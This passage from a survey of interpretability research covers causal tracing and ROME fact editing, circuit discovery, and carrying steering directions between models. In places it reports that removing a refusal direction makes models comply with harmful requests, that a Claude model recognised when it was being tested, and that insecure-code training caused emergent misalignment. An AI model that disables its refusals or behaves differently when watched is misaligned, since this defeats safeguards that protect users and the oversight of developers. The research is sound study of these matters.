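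Testing on new words does not reliably expose parasite features. In another experiment, the map learned to make Llama's judgement of a review depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. The training sentences used nouns such as "movie" and "meal", and the test sentences used different nouns and adjectives, such as "concert" and "impressive". On the test sentences, swapping in the other topic still made the target judgement, on average, 37 times more likely relative to the alternative. A parasite feature can work on new words because it relies on directions that separate whole categories of words, whereas a lookup table fails on new names. Comparing the model with an untrained copy would probably not help either, because training creates these directions.

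### How many swaps, and which ones

A claim can also escape refutation if nobody says which interventions it covers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a 2026 paper by Asiaee, treats the reported score as an estimate of an average:

θ = average score over inputs drawn from D and interventions drawn from Π

D and Π are the distributions of inputs and interventions that the claim is about. If each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped, θ measures how well the algorithm performs under mild interference. With a 50% chance, the test is much more demanding, and the same algorithm may get a different score.

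For a number of tests n fixed in advance, and a score between 0 and 1, the estimate is within this distance of θ with probability at least 1 − δ:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. The guarantee does not hold if researchers keep checking the score and stop when they like it. Asiaee gives a version that allows for this, with a margin of about 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps. In his experiments, a method that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests. Researchers may also concentrate on swaps they expect to fail, as long as they reweight the results so that the estimate still refers to Π.

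Asiaee applied these methods to networks that classify handwritten digits and to circuits for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. Some high scores held up, but some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. Guarantees like these protect against chance and selective stopping, but not against a bad alignment map. The method takes the map as given, so it could correctly certify the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models.

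### What a refutable claim has to specify

The five steps for restating a claim about a component already include naming a result that would refute it. When researchers have to search for a variable, they also need to limit the search. The table applies this to the claim that a model marks the position of the repeated name.

| What the claim specifies | Example | Error this guards against |
|---|---|---|
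| The place and number of dimensions | One direction in the state at the last word, halfway through the network | Searching until something fits |
| The maps allowed, chosen in advance | Rotations only | A map that works as a lookup table |
| Test inputs of a new kind | Names and sentence patterns that the search did not use | Memorised examples |
| An untrained baseline | The same search on a copy with random weights | A map that does the task itself |
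| A control that should fail | The same search for a variable that should not matter, such as the gender of the first name | Parasite features |
| The swaps and the passing score | 2,000 swaps, all of which should change the answer, with an IIA of at least 90% | Scores inflated by swaps that change nothing |
| The effect of removal | The preference for the right name should shrink | A direction that can control the answer but normally doesn't |

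These entries don't name attention heads, so researchers could use them for a transformer or a recurrent network. The choice of maps is the hardest entry to carry over from one architecture to another. A claim limited to rotations could fail for the small recurrent networks described earlier, even though they store a symbol's position. Allowing any non-linear map would make the claim almost impossible to refute. A better option would be to propose a particular non-linear form in advance, for instance that each position is stored at a tenth of the size of the one before, and test only that.

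## What component-level detail allows in editing and debugging

A functional claim can be specific enough to refute and still leave an engineer unsure which weights to change. Suppose researchers establish that a model represents the city where the Space Needle stands and uses it to answer questions. An engineer can then read the city with a probe or change the answer by overwriting the model's internal state, but both require access to that state every time the model runs. If researchers could also identify the weights that store the city, the engineer could make a lasting change by editing those weights once and distributing the edited model. This matters most to developers who publish their weights, because anyone who downloads a model can skip the overwriting step but would have to change the weights again to undo an edit.

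Research on factual recall has tested whether knowing where a model stores something really does help people to change it.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced one method for locating a fact and another for editing it. The first, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its internal states.
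2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but return one internal state to its clean value.

The effect of that state is the amount of the answer's probability that it recovers:

effect = P("Seattle" in the restored run) − P("Seattle" in the corrupted run)

Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes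 the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), tests this idea by rewriting one weight matrix W in a single MLP. It treats W as a memory that turns a key k, here the pattern of neuron activity for a subject, into a value Wk, the information the model retrieves. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

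1. It computes the key k\* by averaging the neuron activity at the end of "Space Needle" over texts with different openings.
2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise stays the same.
3. It changes the matrix so that k\* now retrieves v\*:

W(new) = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

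The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and is used to protect other memories during an edit. Suppose W is (1, 1) and gives a single number, positive for Seattle and negative for Paris. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), which retrieves 1, and another Seattle landmark has the key (0.6, 0.8), which retrieves 1.4. We want the Space Needle to retrieve −1. Without C, the new matrix is (−1, 1), and the other landmark drops to 0.2, which is almost low enough to move it to Paris too. If C gives the other landmark's key ten times the weight of the direction at right angles to it, the new matrix is about (−1, 2.28). The Space Needle still retrieves −1, and the other landmark retrieves 1.22, much closer to its original 1.4.

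Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. The table gives the percentage of successful cases in GPT-2 XL.

| | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rephrasing | Similar subjects keep their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
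| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. However, each edit changes a fact in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a second edit.

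ROME worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where the average tracing effects were also strongest. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

### When the traced layer is not the best layer to edit

Tracing and editing results can agree when averaged over many facts even if tracing is uninformative about any particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two methods fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter transformer, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then applied ROME at those layers and recorded how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

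Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit GPT-J, because edits did not succeed more at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. For many facts, tracing effects were largest at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 still worked.

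This result may be partly due to how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. The 94.7% figure may largely reflect the last layer's failures. But the conclusion also held for scores on rephrased prompts and similar subjects, for a second dataset and for GPT-2 XL.

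Hase and colleagues also checked whether tracing might help with a different kind of edit. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", they tried these changes:

- replacing "Spain" with the answer the model gives when noise hides the university's name
- making "Spain" less likely, to erase the fact
- making "Spain" more likely, to strengthen it
- making the model answer "Spain" even when noise hides the name

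Across these tasks, including the original one, and four editing methods, causal tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer did. It helped most in the last task, which copies the conditions of causal tracing but has little practical use. Knowing where a fact was stored did not help to erase it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer may outweigh the other layers' contributions, because every layer adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. If so, tracing shows which layers happen to carry a fact, while editing shows which layers could carry a new one. A successful edit is then poor evidence that the edited layer held the original fact, although researchers often use edits to confirm where a fact is stored.

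Newer tests support this caution. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's city to layer 16 with one wording of the prompt, and to layers 12 and 20 with two other wordings. The claim that layer 16 stores this fact seems to describe only one of the three prompts, although the model knows the tower is in Paris in all of them.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because editing in Dream kept working in later layers where tracing effects had faded. Two other ways of locating the facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a flaw specific to tracing is unlikely to explain the gap. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict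 Hase and colleagues, since it compares layers, while they asked whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts at a given layer.

### Locating a step instead of an effect on the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is that tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer. This may favour the parts that extract a fact and format it as the prompt requires. If an edit changes only those parts, the fact is still in the model's internal state, and a different kind of prompt may bring it out. They instead targeted their edits at the earlier lookup step, where the model adds facts about a subject to its state.

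One of Guo and colleagues' tasks used athletes and the sports they play. To find the lookup step, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport at each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport, with additional training to preserve other facts and general language ability. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen at random, and the whole model. Most of the selections had the same number of parameters. They averaged the results over three transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

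Editing the lookup layers changed the model's knowledge more thoroughly. When the questions became multiple choice, models edited this way gave the new sport more often than any others, by a margin of more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly erased facts after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

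Probing the edited models gave similar results. After edits guided by tracing, probes could still recover almost all the original sports from the early layers. They could recover fewer after edits to the lookup layers. This result is less independent than the others, because probes were also used to choose the layers to edit. Editing the lookup layers had a small advantage when the task was to change the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player, and the retraining test was informative only for the task with selected athletes.

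The experiment favours localisation, but a functional question guided it. Guo and colleagues first asked when the state begins to carry the athlete's sport, then looked for the weights responsible. The same question helps with debugging. If a model names the wrong sport, an engineer can check whether the right sport ever appears in the state. If it never does, the lookup probably failed and the engineer should examine those MLPs. If it does, changing the lookup is unlikely to fix the problem.

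*Where Identity Lives* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that handle both images and text, to make them forget particular people. It treats a component's causal role in recall and its suitability for editing as separate properties, so it combines tracing with tests on the weights. The MLP layers chosen this way proved important for removing the right identities when training used only examples of what to forget.

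All these successes involve facts, and mostly MLPs. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that facts are the easiest case for editing research, because each one has a clear subject, relation and answer. A skill may behave differently. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and repeatedly measured which connections between weight matrices mattered for a task. They summarised the movement as a distance:

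circuit distance = Σ |effect of a connection before training − its effect after training|

The sum runs over all connections. The circuits changed substantially during unrestricted training, even on a task where the model began with more than 85% accuracy. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLPs. An engineer who identifies the important parts first and trains only those may therefore freeze parts that the task would have come to use. These changes don't prove that restricted training gives worse results, but Chen and colleagues also compared restricted and unrestricted training. They attribute much of localisation's apparent success to its use on knowledge tasks, where MLPs dominate and change little.

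A model's design can also make it more useful to know where a fact is stored. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) examines models with a built-in memory made up of many small stores. If someone edits the fact that Seattle is in Washington, the answer to "Which state is the Space Needle in?" should change too. It will change only if the model reads the fact from the same place for this two-step question as for a direct one. In these models, a single store supplied 93% to 98% of the weight when the model read a fact, and changing the wrong store left recall intact. The study therefore checks that direct and two-step questions use the same store before assuming that an edit to it will change the answers to both.

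### The cost of finding an answer

Naming components also clearly makes the search easier once somebody has proposed a component. GPT-J has 28 layers, so an engineer who thinks that one layer's MLP holds a fact has 28 candidates to test. It is less clear that naming components helps an engineer find the right set of parts from scratch.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed such searches mathematically. One problem they study is finding a sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the rest are switched off. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose just 10 neurons out of 1,000, too many to check one by one. They prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network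 unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The problem remains hard in shallow networks, and for many of the problems they study, even finding a good approximate answer is intractable.

A sufficient circuit with at least one essential neuron is easier to find than the smallest sufficient circuit. A researcher can start with the whole network, which is sufficient by definition, and switch off one neuron after another until the output changes. The circuit just before that change is sufficient, and the last neuron switched off is essential to it. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 tests. The circuit may include many superfluous neurons, but it gives an engineer a place to intervene.

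These are worst-case results for networks made only of MLPs, so a particular trained model may be easier to analyse. They do show that asking about components does not generally reduce the computation a search takes. A search takes less computation when the question already names a small number of candidates.

Functional questions have different drawbacks. Using distributed alignment search on the John-and-Mary sentence in GPT-2 small, testing five proposed algorithms with two variables each, at 168 locations and with three subspace sizes, would require 5,040 separate searches. Each search is an ordinary training run, so the total is manageable for a small model, but the right algorithm might not be among the five. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers working from the top down cannot discover an algorithm that nobody specified in advance.

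In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) convert a transformer's weights into a program in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Its "select" operation scores how much each position should draw on the others, as attention does. "Aggregate" uses those scores to compute a weighted average, and element-wise operations correspond to the MLPs.

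A program that finds the more common symbol in a sequence needs very little component-level detail. Given "a b a", it averages the three positions with equal weight, which gives 2/3 for "a" and 1/3 for "b". It then outputs "a", the symbol with the larger share.

Huang and colleagues prove that they can translate any transformer built like GPT-2 into a program with identical outputs, provided that its normalisation steps behave linearly. The direct translation is far too long to read. It gives each path through the network its own variable, so if a layer has H attention heads, the number of variables n grows as follows:

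n(after the layer) = (H + 1) × n(before the layer) + 1

The number of variables starts at two, one for the tokens and one for their positions, and would reach about 5 × 10¹³ in a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads. Huang and colleagues therefore build the program in stages and remove whatever has no causal effect on the output. They also replace learned operations with simple ones from a library where they can. A program passes if its predictions match the model's at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

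Huang and colleagues tested the method on small transformers trained on formal tasks. It often recovered short programs from models that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, for tasks such as finding the majority symbol, copying a sequence or counting brackets. It failed on models that could not handle longer inputs. They take this as a sign that those models rely on more tangled mechanisms, though failing to find a short program does not show that none exists.

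This method depends heavily on architecture, since a state-space model has no attention for "select" to describe, but the procedure it finds depends on architecture less. Researchers could test whether a recurrent network counts the symbols and outputs the most common one, without having had to guess that procedure beforehand.

### Choosing questions by what they help people do

Reverse-engineering a model takes a lot of work and has uncertain benefits, so some researchers have changed how they choose questions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included Neel Nanda announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems it considers important for making advanced AI safe and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. It first tries simple methods, such as prompting,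 steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and recommends designing new methods only after these have failed.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested. Simple steering worked better there than complex methods. Subtracting a direction for this awareness raised the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum review of the proposal. This required a direction in activation space, but not knowing which parts of the model produced it. On the pragmatic view, researchers can ask either functional or component-level questions if they help with the task.

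The same review objects that the team does not explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. In this example, the score alone cannot show whether 8% is closer to how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, or whether the steering disturbed something else that affects behaviour. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises the broader objection that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before he had worked out the theory.

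Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatic position using ideas from causal inference. They accept that proxy tasks are useful but want researchers to be able to say when success on one should carry over to other conditions. They ask researchers to specify the exact quantity that would answer the question, the interventions needed to measure it, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

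The dispute over ROME shows why this is useful. Tracing measures how much of an answer returns when researchers restore a state, while editing success measures how much an answer changes when they alter weights. Researchers who had written down both quantities would have had less reason to assume that one predicted the other. But Hase and colleagues had to run an experiment to show how weak the connection was, and that experiment measured usefulness directly, as pragmatists favour. The two approaches therefore seem more complementary than conflicting.

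### Which losses are inherent

A functional claim can be true of many networks because it does not specify their weights. However precise it is, it cannot identify which weights to edit, so a permanent edit also requires asking about the particular network.

A second inherent loss is the ability to predict an edit's side effects, which depend on what else the edited weights do. Even an exact description of how GPT-2 small handles repeated names would not reveal that its induction heads have a second function. Testing the edited model on similar subjects and other tasks can expose damage, but only on the inputs tested.

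Other losses come from stopping at a description that is too vague. "The model knows the athlete's sport" is functional but not specific enough to guide an edit. Guo and colleagues worked out where to look from a more specific claim, also functional, that the sport first appears in the state as the model finishes reading the name. In some cases researchers also don't need to propose an algorithm in advance, because decompilation can supply one, though so far only for small models.

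The tracing results also suggest that the functional view loses less than it might seem to by leaving out components, because a component-level answer may not show where to edit either. To remove a fact, a developer would do better to find the stage where it first appears in the state, edit the weights that write it there, and then check whether it returns under new wording or after retraining. The first and last steps apply to any network with readable states, but the editing step has to be worked out again for each architecture. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, for example, had to try ROME on several of Mamba's weight matrices to find which ones ROME could edit.

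## Whether a finding in one model holds in another

Researchers often study a small model because it takes less compute to run and is easier to analyze, hoping that larger models work the same way. They have to check whether this is true, because functional questions carry over to new models more easily than their answers do. Three studies from 2026, all on transformers, tested how much carries over.

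The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is one reason to expect findings to carry over between models. It holds that as networks get larger, they represent their inputs in increasingly similar ways, even if their architectures, objectives and training data differ, because they all approach the same statistical model of the world behind the data. If so, a direction found in one model should have a counterpart in many others. However, two models could represent a sentence similarly and still use different procedures to process it.

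### Comparing two algorithms without describing either

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, offers a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm before anyone knows what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva call this relation interpretive equivalence. Their definition of it compares all the networks that could implement each algorithm. Nobody can list all of these, so their procedure, which they call congruity, samples a few:

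1. In each model, find the attention heads that make no difference to the task.
2. Make variants of each model by changing what those heads output. The variants should still use the original algorithm.
3. Take two variants of model A and one of model B. Measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's. Score 1 if A's variants are at least as close to each other as to B's, and 0 otherwise.
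4. Do the same with A and B exchanged.
5. Repeat this for n rounds, add up the scores to get s, and compute:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If both models use the same algorithm, all the variants come from one pool, and each model's own variant should be the closer one about half the time. s/n and congruity are then both about 1. If each model's own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. Suppose A's own variant is closer in 95 of 100 rounds and B's is closer in 92. Then s is 187, s/n is 1.87, and congruity is 0.13.

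Sun and Toneva checked the procedure against known answers, using a task in which a network decides whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four of which begin by sorting the list. One of these four then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The remaining two algorithms look for duplicates, for instance by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any count appears twice. Sun and Toneva trained 100 transformers of various sizes to implement each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

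Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting models and duplicate-finding models, so it also seems to reflect degrees of similarity. Real models may be harder to compare. Sun and Toneva trained all the networks for one algorithm to match a single hand-built transformer, which may have made their activations more alike than the algorithm alone requires.

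They then turned to the John-and-Mary task, for which earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit and Pythia models of all sizes share another. Congruity gave the same grouping, averaging 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. On this evidence, a researcher could study how the 160-million-parameter Pythia model does the task and expect the answer to hold for the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

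With only two families, the result can't show that the algorithm set them apart. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design details, and a procedure that detected those differences would have produced similar scores. Two cross-family pairs (Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small) scored higher than the others, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

A congruity score also needs a baseline. Another experiment compared two tasks in GPT-2, predicting the next token of ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48, higher than the average for two different sorting algorithms. The score probably also depends on how much the variants differ from the original, since it is easier for another model to look as close to the original as a heavily altered copy does.

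Sun and Toneva prove a bound that helps to explain when similar activations are good evidence of a shared algorithm:

distance between two algorithms ≤ spread of each algorithm's implementations + difference in activations + error terms

The spread is the largest distance between two networks that implement the same algorithm. An algorithm described only as "outputs the right name" fits every model that can do the task, so its spread is very large and similar activations guarantee almost nothing. The bound is more useful for an algorithm described in detail, because fewer networks fit it.

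The procedure also depends on components more than its aim suggests, because researchers have to identify the heads that don't matter. This is easier than tracing a circuit, since they can score each head separately. Even after finding high congruity, they have to interpret one of the two models to learn what the shared algorithm is.

### Carrying a direction into another model

A developer who wants to monitor or steer a model may not need to know whether it shares a whole algorithm with another. It would be enough if a direction found in one model worked in the other. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this on 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. That gives up to 110 pairs of a source model and a target model. They carried three tools across:

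- The refusal direction is the average activation on 128 harmful instructions minus the average on 128 harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.
- The correctness direction averages, over 50 questions, the activation for the right answer minus the mean activation for the wrong ones. Researchers use it to choose between candidate answers.
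- The sentiment probe separates positive from negative reviews using the difference between their average activations.

A direction can't simply be copied, because the two models' activations have different coordinates and often different lengths. Armstrong and colleagues therefore ran both models on the same prompts and learned a linear map between their residual streams. Let X hold the source's activations, with one row per prompt, and let Y hold the target's, both with their averages subtracted. Ridge regression finds the matrix W that minimises:

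‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps W small. If d is a direction in the source, the carried direction is dW, rescaled to a standard length. Neither step requires labels from the target. To measure success, they compared the carried direction with the target's own:

recovery = (effect of carried direction − no intervention) / (effect of own direction − no intervention)

Suppose a model normally refuses 2% of harmless requests. Adding its own refusal direction raises this to 72%, while adding the direction carried over from another model raises it to 37%. The carried direction then recovers 35 of the 70 percentage points, or 50%.

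The results depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. The table shows percentage recovery for refusal and for correctness on two sets of questions, ARC (science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For sentiment, it shows the probe's accuracy. The targets' own probes were 89.5% accurate.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
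| School maths problems only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| The same questions plus unlabelled task prompts | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| No map, random direction in the target | 1 | −150 | −6 | 52.2 |

For refusal, the task prompts were harmful and harmless instructions, and 16 of each were enough to bring average recovery to 102%. One example used a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B to steer Llama-3.1-70B, which was asked to name three jobs related to computer programming. With a map built from ordinary questions alone, the model listed the jobs as usual. When task prompts were added to the map's data, it replied, "I can't help with that information." Model size mattered little. A direction from a one-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101% of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter one.

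Recovery can exceed 100% partly because they compared directions at a single strength for each target. In one run of the experiment, recovery over the whole range of strengths was 95%. Removing a carried refusal direction worked less well than adding one, with a recovery of 82%. Removal requires a direction estimated at one layer to match the target at every layer. When they fitted a separate map and direction for each layer, recovery rose to 101%.

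### What the map's training prompts cover

Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences by coverage, meaning how much the map's training prompts vary along the direction being carried. For a direction d, the coverage score is:

c = ‖dS‖ / ‖d‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

S multiplies the part of d along each axis by v/(v + λ), where v is how much the prompts vary along that axis. Suppose λ is 1 and d lies equally along two axes. If the prompts vary by 99 along the first axis and not at all along the second, S multiplies the two parts by 0.99 and 0, and the score is 0.70. New prompts that vary by 9 along the second axis would raise the score to 0.95.

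If the two models' activations correspond linearly, the expected carried direction differs from the target's own by an angle that coverage limits:

sin(angle) ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

Here κ, which is at least 1, measures how much the correspondence shrinks this direction compared with others. Adding task prompts raised average coverage for refusal from 0.88 to 0.995. If κ is 1, this lowers the largest possible angle from about 28 degrees to about 6. Across 3,500 refusal runs, recovery averaged 99% where coverage was at least 0.95, and 4% where it was below 0.8. Coverage did not help choose between source models when the map's training prompts stayed the same.

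Prompts on the right subject can still give poor coverage. The 5,400 ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet recovery on ARC was only 16%. The correctness direction comes from comparing activations for questions followed by candidate answers, but the map was fitted only on the questions.

Coverage also helps explain an earlier negative result. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps for 20 pairs of models and scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average, and negative for worse ones. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had a mean R² of −3.83 on arithmetic, and maps fitted on arithmetic had a mean of −1.73 on TruthfulQA. *Thinking in Different Spaces* takes this as strong evidence that models handle the two kinds of reasoning in orthogonal subspaces.

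In the later study, a map fitted on one of nine domains averaged 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the others. A single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47, so the failures disappeared once the training prompts included the domain. A map's failure on a new domain is therefore poor evidence that the models have nothing in common there. The claim about separate subspaces could still be true, since one linear map can treat two orthogonal subspaces differently.

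Another negative result concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code and counted how many of 115 responses contained unwanted code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction reduced the count by 21 to 51. Subtracting a direction taken from another model clearly reduced the count in six of the 12 pairs, by 13 to 46. But in all six, subtracting a random direction of the same size reduced it by at least half as much. Syed concludes that directions from other models disrupt the target model generally instead of correcting its misalignment.

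Poor coverage may have contributed here too, although nobody has tested this. Syed's direction is the difference between a model before and after the insecure-code training, but he fitted the maps only on activations from before that training. The fitting data may therefore have contained little information about how the training changed the models.

### How much a carried refusal direction shows

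Armstrong and colleagues take the transfer of refusal as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models. The 102% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Even if two models had nothing in common except that each separated harmful from harmless instructions along its own direction, a regression fitted on such instructions would map one direction to the other, and the mapped direction would then steer the target model.

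The 54% from ordinary questions is stronger evidence of shared structure, because the regression was not fitted to harmful instructions. It would also help to test an untrained source network, the control that revealed over-flexible alignment maps. If a refusal direction built in an untrained network steered the target, the effect would come from the map, since the source had learned nothing. Armstrong and colleagues used random directions as controls, which rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect, but not the possibility that the map produces it.

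Carrying a refusal direction also saves no work, as they acknowledge, because it still requires harmful and harmless prompts, and a direction built in the target from the same 16 of each recovered 97%. The other tools save more. The carried correctness direction replaced about 25 labelled questions on ARC. Without labels, the best direction they found in the target did worse there than the model's usual way of choosing answers. A sentiment probe carried with the help of ten unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labelled reviews.

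### Similar representations and dissimilar ones

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, are more sceptical about transfer. They gave 16 models from eight families 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and common misconceptions. To compare the models' activations, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y again hold two models' activations on the same problems, with averages subtracted. Roughly, CKA measures whether problems with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating either model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number does not change it.

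Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before this point and 0.274 in the later layers. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but produce their answers differently, so findings about early processing should transfer between models, while findings about late-layer reasoning probably won't.

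Models were also slightly more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most of them got right (0.830). Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, we would expect the opposite, since models should agree most where they represent the world accurately. In maths, however, CKA was higher on the easy problems (0.89) than on the hard ones (0.76).

Randomly initialised networks scored higher than trained ones (0.864 compared with 0.612), which is the biggest problem with these figures. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design. Two untrained networks have learned nothing, but both may preserve similarities already present in the text. The score of 0.875 before the decision is therefore not evidence that training made the models converge.

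The low score after the decision, 0.274, is also uncertain. It is hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that Usama and Chang report for deep layers elsewhere in the same paper. Armstrong and colleagues measured 0.76 to 0.85 between three quarters of the way through the network and the final layer. They used different models, and ordinary questions instead of reasoning problems, which may account for part of the gap. Usama and Chang also cite other researchers' findings that CKA can change when a model's function does not, and that the ratio of examples to dimensions can by itself bring CKA close to its maximum.

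### Correctness that researchers can decode but models may not use

Usama and Chang also trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to predict whether a second model would. The probe's predictions for the second model were right 66% of the time, compared with 55% with shuffled labels. Always predicting the more common outcome, which doesn't use the activations at all, would have been right 62.9% of the time. The probe was only about 3 percentage points more accurate than that, although it was more accurate in 78 of 91 model pairs.

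To test whether the models use this information, the researchers removed the directions most predictive of correctness, which changed only 1.5% of answers. This test covered the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved, so they repeated it on problems that at least ten had solved. There, 5.5% of answers changed, averaged over eight models. They call the information epiphenomenal, meaning it is present but has little effect on the answer.

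The result resembles the one for phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer. It has the usual limits of such tests, since the same information may survive elsewhere or in a non-linear form. There is also little reason to expect a model to use this particular information. A state that predicts success might encode how hard or familiar the problem is, and a model can add numbers without using information about how easy the sum is.

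### Why the studies seem to clash

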